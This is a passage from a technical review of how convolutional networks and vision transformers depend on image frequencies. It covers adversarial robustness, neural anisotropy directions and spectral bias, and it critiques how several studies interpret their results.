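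A cleaner comparison kept the network and images fixed and changed only the labels. After one epoch with correct labels, a ResNet-18 could already classify about 40% of the training images from the frequencies inside radius 4. With shuffled labels, it learned almost nothing from those frequencies. The difference must therefore come from the relation between images and labels rather than from the architecture.

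Other work also suggests that the dataset matters. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) cites Maiya and colleagues (2021) as part of the evidence that successful perturbations can lie in different parts of the spectrum for different datasets.

### Neural anisotropy directions

Four months after their study of margins, the same four researchers published the best evidence for the architecture's side. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, built a family of classification tasks that differ only in the direction that carries the label. Each input is

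x = y · v + noise at right angles to v,

where v is a single wave on a 32 × 32 image. The noise had a standard deviation of 3 in every other direction. All the tasks are equally hard for a method without a preferred direction, and plain logistic regression handles them well.

With 10,000 training images, the standard convolutional networks ResNet-18, VGG and DenseNet fitted nearly all the training labels at every frequency, but they did well on new images only for some waves. DenseNet generalized on only a few of the tasks. The training settings were not tuned for each network, so the exact accuracies mean little, but the differences between frequencies within one network are large.

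Much of the bias came from pooling, which combines neighbouring values into fewer values. Removing the pooling layers made the accuracies at different frequencies similar. Pooling can lose information. For example, averaging the first two pixels and the last two pixels of a four-pixel strip turns (1, −1, 1, −1) into (0, 0), so no later layer can use the alternation. On longer inputs, several waves become identical after pooling, and noise in one then obscures the signal in another.

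Pooling can also slow learning even when it loses no information. In a linear model of a pooling network, if the pooling filter weakens the informative wave, the loss curves much more sharply in the noise directions than in the signal direction. The learning rate must then be small enough for the sharply curved directions, so progress along the signal direction is slow.

To find an architecture's preferred directions without training it on thousands of tasks, they used the matrix

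C = average of ∇f(x) · ∇f(x)ᵀ over random starting weights,

where ∇f(x) is the input gradient. The eigenvectors of C, ordered by eigenvalue, are their estimate of the neural anisotropy directions. A high eigenvalue means that an untrained network already responds strongly to changes in that direction. When they used these directions in place of waves, test accuracy fell steadily from the first directions to the last. ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, which did best on ordinary image benchmarks, had the strongest bias.

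The directions also mattered on CIFAR-10. The researchers planted an artificial feature that revealed the label in every training image, but not in the test images. When the feature lay along one of the first directions, a ResNet-18 learned it and did badly on the test images, but when it lay along one of the last, the network made little use of it and generalized almost normally. (Ortega Caro and colleagues tested architectures with similar planted features, defined by frequency.) In a second test, the researchers reversed the order of the directions in all images, so that the content along the first direction moved to the last. This rotation removes no information, and the networks still fitted the training set, but their test accuracy dropped sharply.

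This last result can be reconciled with the frequency exchange on MNIST and ImageNet, after which the margins followed the data, because the two experiments measured different things. A network can move its boundary to wherever the informative features are and still learn those features less well than before.

### An interaction of the two

Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2024), in *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks*, tried to explain how the influences of architecture and data combine by studying how the same gradient matrix C changes during training. For simple fully connected and convolutional networks at the start of training, they found that the change corresponds to the covariance of the training data projected onto C. Directions in which the data vary but the untrained network hardly responds therefore contribute little to the change.

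*On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) summarizes the hypothesis, roughly, as neural anisotropy directions persisting throughout training, which would leave some directions almost unused. The derivation covers only the very start of training. The evidence for later training is experimental, from synthetic data and CIFAR-10.

One of the synthetic tasks places the two classes on concentric circles in a plane, with noise in all other dimensions. A fully connected network with one hidden layer can learn the task for any plane, but a ResNet-18 seldom generalized when the plane was random. It learned the circular boundary when its architecture responds to both axes of the plane, and failed when it responds to only one.

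A linear example shows the same kind of interaction. On the input (3, −1, 1, −1), a two-layer convolutional network uses only the alternation and has a Fourier-ℓ∞ radius of 3. Adding a fixed first layer that averages each pixel with its left neighbour removes the alternation and weakens the one-cycle wave, so the coefficients that reach the trainable layers have magnitudes 1, 0.71, 0 and 0.71. The network then uses only the constant wave, and its radius falls to 1.

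If the fixed layer multiplies frequency k by m[k], small starting weights at that frequency grow at a rate proportional to |m[k]| · |ẑ[k]|, where z is again the label-weighted average of the training inputs. The dominant frequencies that Pinson and colleagues found in linear networks correspond to the case where m is the same at every frequency. With pooling or another fixed filter, the frequency with the largest product tends to dominate, so predicting it requires both factors.

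### Convolutional networks compared with transformers

If architecture matters, different architectures trained on the same images should be vulnerable at different frequencies. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested four convolutional networks and three vision transformers on CIFAR-10, with further tests on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. They attacked each network, then passed the original and attacked images through a low-pass filter, gradually raising its cutoff.

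With a low cutoff, the convolutional networks had almost the same accuracy on original and attacked images. As the cutoff rose, accuracy on attacked images climbed to about 40% and then fell to zero, while accuracy on original images kept rising. The damage therefore came from middle and high frequencies. For the transformers, accuracy was already 10 to 20 points lower on attacked images at low cutoffs, and the gap widened quickly, which suggests that the damage came from low and middle frequencies.

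The pattern held for four attack methods and agrees with the lower-frequency perturbations that Ortega Caro and colleagues found for transformers. However, standard vision transformers often take 224 × 224-pixel images, and enlarging a CIFAR-10 image to that size puts nearly all of its content in the lowest seventh of the spectrum. If the transformers received enlarged images, "low frequency" means something different for them, and part of the contrast could come from the scale.

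Training, as well as architecture, affects which frequencies a network is sensitive to. Chen and colleagues swapped frequency bands between original and attacked images for two versions of a ResNet-18. Middle and high frequencies caused the errors in the version with standard training, while low and middle frequencies caused them in the adversarially trained version.

### Few frequencies and low frequencies

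The linear theory predicts that a trained network is sensitive to few frequencies, but it doesn't predict that they are low. Most of the experiments above only compare low frequencies with high ones. The frequency exchange result is consistent with the theory, but it would be equally consistent with a fully connected network. Averaging spectra over many images can even hide sparsity, because if each image's gradient used only a few frequencies but these differed between images, the average would look evenly spread.

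Neural anisotropy directions can reveal a network's bias towards particular frequencies, but not a bias towards using few frequencies. In a linear convolutional network without pooling, with independent random starting weights of equal variance, each β̂[k] is a product of two random numbers whose average size is the same at every frequency. The matrix C then has equal eigenvalues, so there is no preferred direction. Yet gradient descent on this network favours predictors that are sparse in the Fourier domain. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also found that the preferred directions of real networks are not all sparse in that domain. Those of ResNet-18 look like combs, with many separate spikes.

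One study did find striking sparsity. Karantzas, Besier and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robustness and Generalization of Artificial Neural Networks Through Fourier Masks*, trained a VGG11 network on 4,710 greyscale photographs from five ImageNet classes and then froze its weights. They multiplied the Fourier coefficients of the input by a mask M and adjusted the mask to minimize

(change in the network's loss)² + λ · Σ |M[k]|.

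The first term keeps the network's performance unchanged, and the second pushes the mask towards zero. With a single mask for all validation images, accuracy was 89.2%, compared with 89.6% without a mask. Masks fitted to individual images kept very few frequencies. The filtered images looked like textures and people could not recognize them, but the network still classified all of them correctly. Removing these frequencies instead left the images recognizable to people but reduced the network's accuracy from 100% to 54%.

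A sparse mask doesn't imply sparse weights, however, because the penalty on M produces sparsity by itself. In the running example, the fully connected predictor x/12 uses all four frequencies, and frequency 0 contributes three quarters of its output. Of the masks that leave this output unchanged, (4/3, 0, 0, 0) has the smallest penalty. The method would therefore identify a single essential frequency for a network that has no Fourier bias. Comparing convolutional and fully connected networks under the same penalty could separate the penalty's effect from the architecture's, but Karantzas and colleagues studied only convolutional networks.

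Karantzas and colleagues also found that a simple classifier could identify an image's class from its mask alone in 84% of cases, and that applying an image's original mask to its attacked version restored the correct label in 59%. They take this as strong evidence that attacks rely mostly on frequencies outside the mask. But they had fitted each mask to keep the network's output on the correct class, so the mask may itself push the network towards that class.

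### Robust networks and low frequencies

Adversarially trained networks rely more on low frequencies. Karantzas and colleagues found that adversarial training shifted their masks towards low frequencies, though unevenly across orientations. Training on rescaled images also shifted the masks towards low frequencies, while training on rotated images shifted them towards high ones. Wang and colleagues saw smoother first-layer filters after adversarial training. Chen and colleagues' result also fits this pattern, since the remaining weaknesses of their robust networks were at low and middle frequencies.

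Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that adversarial training increased margins most at high frequencies, although on CIFAR-10 its perturbations were mostly at low frequencies. They suggest that small changes to the training images can make a network switch from one set of features to another. A fully connected network did this on artificial data with two informative features, a strong one that required a complicated boundary and a weak one that required only a linear boundary. The network switched abruptly from the strong feature to the weak one when the weak one reached a certain strength.

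These results don't show that relying on low frequencies makes a network robust, and in the linear theory it need not. In the running example, the convolutional predictor has 100% of its squared length at frequency 0, compared with 75% for the fully connected predictor, but it has the smaller radius in both ℓ2 and pixel-ℓ∞.

Interventions provide better evidence than correlations. Wang and colleagues smoothed the first-layer filters of a trained network by adding each weight's eight neighbours to it. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 85.6% to 63.1%. Under a PGD attack of size 0.03, accuracy rose from 0.3% to 8.6%, still below the 10% a network would get by giving every image the same label. Adversarial training reached 40.3% under the same attack. They conclude that robust networks tend to have smooth filters but that smooth filters do not always make a network robust.

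### Brain-guided networks

Shao and colleagues made the most direct test in May 2026. They started with seven networks that earlier work had trained to classify images while matching their internal features to human brain scans. Each network was matched to a different region along the visual pathway that supports object recognition. The networks guided by later regions were more robust to pixel-ℓ∞ attacks.

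Frequency reliance here is the share of the energy of successful perturbations that falls in each band. Across the seven guided networks and three controls, the gain in robustness had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the share below 3.5 cycles per image and −0.81 with the share in the highest band, 56 to 112 cycles. The correlation was highest, at 0.98, for a middle band of 28 to 56 cycles on which human object recognition depends. But any property that changes steadily from earlier to later brain regions would also correlate with robustness in this set of networks.

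They therefore trained new ResNet-18 networks to rely on chosen bands. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they randomized the phases outside the chosen band, which destroys the image structure there but leaves the strength of every wave unchanged. Measurements confirmed that reliance moved to the intended band. Networks pushed towards the middle band, either alone or together with the lowest band, became less robust. Networks pushed towards low frequencies alone were as robust as before or slightly more so.

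For a direct comparison, Shao and colleagues trained two low-frequency networks with nearly the same procedure as the brain-guided ones. One shifted about twice as far towards low frequencies as the guided networks but was no more robust than any of them. The other shifted up to four times as far but was only as robust as a guided network whose reliance on low frequencies had barely changed. They conclude that the shift in frequencies is largely a by-product of learning more human-like features and not the main cause of robustness.

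The study covers one architecture and 50 ImageNet classes, and a perturbation's spectrum is only an indirect measure of what a network uses to classify. Even so, the comparison shows that the size of a low-frequency shift is a poor predictor of how much robustness improves. It does not settle the question of sparsity, because the shares of energy in broad bands do not measure how many frequencies a network uses within each band.

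### A case where low-frequency reliance went with less robustness

Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, found the opposite relation. They fine-tuned CLIP models, pretrained to match images with captions, on CIFAR-10. They changed how strongly the models responded to low frequencies relative to high ones by smoothing the activation functions of a ResNet-50 or rescaling the normalization layers of a vision transformer. The table lists four settings for each model, with accuracy under a PGD attack of size 0.03.

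| Model | Low-to-high sensitivity ratio | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.59, 2.01, 2.24, 2.39 | 41%, 41%, 28%, 27% |
| vision transformer | 2.64, 2.77, 3.18, 3.31 | 33%, 23%, 22%, 17% |

A larger ResNet showed the same tendency less regularly. The attacks appear to have been weak, though. A well-tuned multi-step attack should do at least as much damage as a single-step one, but the multi-step attack left the unmodified ResNet-50 at 88% accuracy, while a single-step attack with the same budget reduced it to 54%. Smoother activations also give an attacker more useful gradients, so the smoothed networks may have been easier to attack only with these methods.

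By contrast, Li and colleagues (2023) reported that placing a fixed low-pass filter in front of a network can improve robustness. Shao and colleagues caution that such a filter also changes the gradients the attack uses, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from removing high frequencies.

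## Frequencies in the image and frequencies of the learned function

Chang and colleagues compared a network's sensitivity to low and high image frequencies and used the ratio to measure how simple the network's function is. This mixes two meanings of "frequency". An image frequency describes how fast brightness changes from pixel to pixel, and the earlier sections used only this meaning. A function frequency describes how fast the network's output changes as the whole image changes. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Frequency Principle*, distinguish the two and call function frequency "response frequency". He, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization*, warn that researchers widely confuse them.

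### Stripes and average brightness

For a four-pixel image x, let a(x) be the average brightness and let s(x) = (x[0] − x[1] + x[2] − x[3])/4 be the strength of an alternating stripe pattern. Up to scale, s is the earlier convolutional predictor for (3, −1, 1, −1). Its weights have the highest possible image frequency, but s is linear, so its output changes at a constant rate along any straight line through input space, and only a constant function varies more slowly.

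By contrast, sin(100 · a(x)) treats all pixels alike, so its image frequency is zero, but its output goes through a full cycle whenever the average brightness rises by 0.063. The table shows how two perturbations affect each function. Their size, π/100 or about 0.031, is close to the usual pixel-ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Function | Image frequency | Function frequency | Brighten every pixel by 0.031 | Add stripes of ±0.031 |
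|---|---|---|---|---|
| a(x) | lowest | lowest | rises by 0.031 | no change |
| s(x) | highest | lowest | no change | rises by 0.031 |
| sin(100 · a(x)) | lowest | high | reverses sign | no change |
| sin(100 · s(x)) | highest | high | no change | reverses sign |

The pattern across pixels determines which perturbation has an effect, and the function frequency determines how large it must be. The function sin(ω⟨v, x⟩) has evenly spaced decision boundaries, and the distance between neighbouring ones is π/(ω‖v‖∗), where ‖·‖∗ is the dual of the norm used to measure distance. Doubling ω halves this distance in every norm. The ratio between distances in different norms depends only on v, so the trade-offs between pixel and Fourier norms depend on image frequency.

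The Fourier transform of a function on images splits it into waves of the form sin(⟨k, x⟩) and cos(⟨k, x⟩), where k is a vector with one entry per pixel. The function frequency is the length of k, and the image frequencies are those of k viewed as an image. For sin(100 · s(x)), k is (25, −25, 25, −25), and for sin(100 · a(x)) it is (25, 25, 25, 25). Both vectors have length 50, so the two functions have the same function frequency but different image frequencies.

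### Spectral bias

Spectral bias, which Xu and colleagues call the frequency principle, concerns the frequencies of the learned function. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer ReLU network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves in one variable z, with 5 to 50 cycles between z = 0 and z = 1. The network learned the slow waves first, even when the fastest wave was ten times as strong as the slowest. In a network trained on a similar target, random changes to the weights damaged the fast waves more than the slow ones.

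Images have too many pixels for the learned function's Fourier transform to be computed directly, so tests on images are indirect. Rahaman and colleagues added the wave sin(k‖x‖) to the labels of two classes of MNIST digits, where ‖x‖ is the Euclidean length of the image x. A low-frequency wave hurt performance on held-out digits with correct labels. When the wave was high-frequency, the network learned the correct labels first and the wave only later, so its best score during training barely fell.

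Xu and colleagues split the labels into a low-frequency and a high-frequency part. They computed the low-frequency part by replacing each image's label with a weighted average of the labels of nearby images, which smooths the labels over the dataset without blurring the images. The error fell faster on the low-frequency part than on the high-frequency part for a fully connected network on MNIST, and for a small convolutional network and VGG16 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 networks were trained with the standard classification loss, so the effect is not limited to regression.

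### Why slow functions come first

One explanation is that a hidden unit computing tanh(wx) contains all frequencies, but their strength falls off exponentially. For w = 0.5, frequency 1 is about 23 times as strong as frequency 2, and for w = 0.1 the ratio is more than six million. Adjusting a small weight therefore changes the low-frequency part of the output far more than the high-frequency part. Xu and colleagues proved that, for a single input and one hidden layer of tanh units, the lower of two unlearned frequencies has the larger gradient for almost all small weights. The share of exceptions shrinks exponentially as the weights get smaller.

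ReLU units have kinks, so their high frequencies fall off only as a power of the frequency. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) notes that this weakens the bias toward low frequencies. Rahaman and colleagues pointed out that a ReLU network needs a steep function, and therefore large weights, to represent strong high frequencies, and that weights grow only gradually in training. In their experiments, the layer norms rose as the network fitted higher-frequency waves.

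For very wide networks, Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019) proved in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* that the training error splits into components that shrink independently at different rates. For example, a component with a rate of 1 falls to 1% of its initial error in 4.6 units of time, while one with a rate of 0.1 takes 46. If the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, the smoother components are easier to learn. According to *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), later work extended such proofs for two-layer networks to unevenly spread inputs. *Spectral methods* (2026) describes this explanation as valid in certain situations and for some architectures.

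### Differences from the convolutional bias

Spectral bias concerns the order of learning and the smoothness of the function at a given time in training. A network with this bias can still fit rapidly varying functions if it trains for long enough. The theorem of Gunasekar and colleagues concerns the limit of training and shows a preference for sparsity, not for low frequencies. It also compares only linear predictors, which all have the same function frequency, so spectral bias does not favor one over another.

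Linear convolutional networks learn image frequencies in order of their strength in the data. Rahaman and colleagues' network, by contrast, learned low-frequency waves first even when they were the weakest.

Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way separates the two biases. Swapping the second and third pixels turns the coarse pattern (1, 1, −1, −1) into the stripes (1, −1, 1, −1), which changes the image frequencies completely. But the distances between images stay the same, so the labels vary just as slowly over input space as before. A fully connected network learns equally well from the shuffled images, apart from random variation, and keeps its spectral bias, but shuffling changes how a convolutional network learns. This is consistent with the control experiment by Tsuzuku and Sato, in which fully connected networks mostly lacked the sensitivity to particular image frequencies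 found in convolutional networks.

### Measuring function frequency in image classifiers

Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, extended the label-noise method to all ten CIFAR-10 classes. They moved some probability from each image's correct class to the others, by an amount that oscillated with the image's Euclidean norm. A network counts as having learned this wave once it predicts the altered labels of held-out images better than the original ones. The networks fitted low-frequency waves almost immediately but did not fit the highest-frequency ones within 250 epochs. Wider networks fitted a given frequency more readily.

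This method requires retraining with altered labels. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues' other method works on networks that are already trained. It gradually blends one test image into another, records the network's outputs along the way, and takes the Fourier transform of this sequence. As training on CIFAR-10 progressed, the outputs varied faster between images of different classes but more slowly between images of the same class. This difference was larger in more accurate networks. Calling a network "smooth" or "complex" as a whole therefore misses much of its behaviour. They did not test adversarial attacks and left robust models to future work.

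The difference between two photographs is mostly low-frequency, so the blending method mainly measures how the output varies along low image frequencies.

### Measuring image frequency in image classifiers

Researchers usually study a network's sensitivity to image frequencies through its input gradient. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, took the gradient's DFT and computed the share of its energy in each ring of frequencies. Networks with standard training were most sensitive to high frequencies on CIFAR-10 and to low ones on SVHN. On ImageNet they were sensitive to a wide range, with a peak in the middle. Adversarial training moved the peak to low frequencies on all three datasets. The spectra of gradient-based attacks closely followed these profiles, as expected, since the attacks use the same gradient.

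Filtering the images provides a complementary test. Removing all but the lowest frequencies reduced a standard ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.9% to 18.6%. The accuracy of a network trained with a penalty on gradient energy at higher frequencies fell only from 87.1% to 78.3%. Networks can also classify many images using only high frequencies. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained and tested ImageNet networks on high-pass images that looked almost blank to people, and the networks still reached more than 50% accuracy.

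None of these measurements determines function frequency. The functions s(x) and sin(100 · s(x)) have the same gradient profile, with all the energy at the alternating wave, although the first is linear and the second oscillates rapidly. The profile also gives only each frequency's share of the gradient's energy, not the gradient's length, so it does not determine how large a successful perturbation must be.

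### Where the two interact

Photographs vary much more along low image frequencies than along high ones, so a bias towards learning less steep functions can look like a bias towards low image frequencies. Suppose two classes differ by ±1 in average brightness and by ±0.01 in stripe strength. To move its output from −1 to +1, a network needs a slope of 1 if it uses brightness and 100 if it uses stripes. Since steep functions take longer to learn, the network will tend to use brightness first. If the stripes were 1,000 times stronger, it would tend to use stripes first.

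Fridovich-Keil and colleagues looked for this interaction by fixing the function frequency of the label noise at 0.038 and varying its direction, where each direction was a wave across the image. The networks learned the noise most easily along low but nonzero image frequencies. The researchers list three possible causes: the training images cover these directions more densely, high-frequency components in photographs are small, and the networks are convolutional.

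The size of the components alone could produce a large effect. At a function frequency of 0.038, one cycle of the noise spans about 26 units. The noise changes substantially from image to image if the images vary by ±10 units along a low-frequency wave. If they vary by only ±0.1 along a high-frequency wave, the sine changes by just ±0.024, which leaves almost nothing to learn. The experiment therefore does not show that the architecture prefers low image frequencies.

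When objects move, a frequency in the image can also become a frequency of the function. As the image (3, −1, 1, −1) shifts one pixel at a time, s takes the values 1.5, −1.5, 1.5 and −1.5, while the average brightness stays at 0.5. The stripe detector is linear in the pixels, but its output oscillates with position at the highest possible frequency.

Rahaman and colleagues found a related effect with data on a flower-shaped curve in the plane. The more petals the curve had, the more easily a network learned high-frequency waves along it. Because such a curve winds back and forth across the plane, a function that varies slowly over the plane can vary quickly along the curve. A function's frequency therefore depends on whether one measures it over the whole input space or only along the data.

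### Does weight decay act as a low-pass filter?

*Frequency Regularization* (Lu, 2025) studies both kinds of frequency under the name "spectral bias". Its main claim is that L2 regularization, or weight decay, acts as a low-pass filter.

In one experiment on function frequency, a small fully connected network learned sin(5x) + sin(20x) + sin(50x), and Lu measured how much of each wave the network captured.

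| Wave | No weight decay | Moderate weight decay | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| sin(5x) | 0.80 | 0.77 | 3% |
| sin(20x) | 0.34 | 0.19 | 43% |
| sin(50x) | 0.07 | 0.05 | 34% |

The column without weight decay shows ordinary spectral bias. Weight decay reduced the two faster waves more than the slow one, but it reduced the middle wave most, so even here the filter is not simply low-pass.

The other experiment concerns image frequency. Lu trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and took the DFT of the 3 × 3 filters in its first layer. High-frequency energy grew to about 5.5 times its initial value without weight decay and to 2.4 times with it. Lu reports this as more than threefold suppression, but the energy still more than doubled with weight decay.

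Lu gives no corresponding figure for low frequencies, so the result cannot establish filtering. Weight decay shrinks weights in general, and halving every weight would cut the high-frequency energy to a quarter without changing the balance between frequencies. The measurement is also coarse, because the DFT of a 3 × 3 filter does not include the alternating wave, which is the highest frequency an image can contain. Later layers can also undo the first layer's effect.

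The robustness tests give mixed support to the idea that weight decay makes the network low-pass. With weight decay, the network was over 6 points more accurate on low-resolution images, as expected of a low-pass network. But it lost accuracy faster under Gaussian noise, which is spread evenly over all image frequencies, so a network that ignored the high ones should resist it better. Yin and colleagues found that putting a low-pass filter in front of a network improved its accuracy under noise. Lu attributes the weakness to overspecialization in low frequencies, but another explanation is that weight decay did not make the network low-pass. Lu's study includes no adversarial attacks, so it provides no evidence about adversarial robustness.

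### Claims that do not follow

*Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) distinguishes the two kinds of frequency but states that networks often learn from low to high in both. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) provide a clear counterexample for image frequencies in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* They generated datasets with four classes, one of which contained frequencies from only a single band. A ResNet-18 learned this class first whichever band it was, including the highest. They present the result as a difference between classification and regression. However, Xu and colleagues found spectral bias in classification too, so the more likely explanation is that the result concerns frequencies in the image rather than frequencies of the learned function.

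A network sensitive to low image frequencies also doesn't necessarily compute a simple function. Chang and colleagues define complexity through the higher derivatives of the output, but estimate it from sensitivity to image frequencies. The higher derivatives of the stripe detector s are all zero, yet it would count as extremely complex on their estimate. Their finding that more complex models better resist gradient-based attacks is therefore about models with relatively more sensitivity to high image frequencies.

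A function does not have to vary rapidly to be vulnerable to small perturbations. Xu and colleagues note that strong high frequencies in the function can let a small change in the image cause a large change in the output, as in adversarial examples, but linear classifiers can be fragile too. Spectral bias cannot explain why the linear convolutional network was so much less robust than the linear fully connected one in the earlier example of an image with one bright pixel.

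Measuring an image corruption's frequencies correctly can still lead to wrong predictions about robustness. Yin and colleagues trained a network on images with added noise that matched the frequency spectrum of fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, as intended, but its accuracy on images with the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%.
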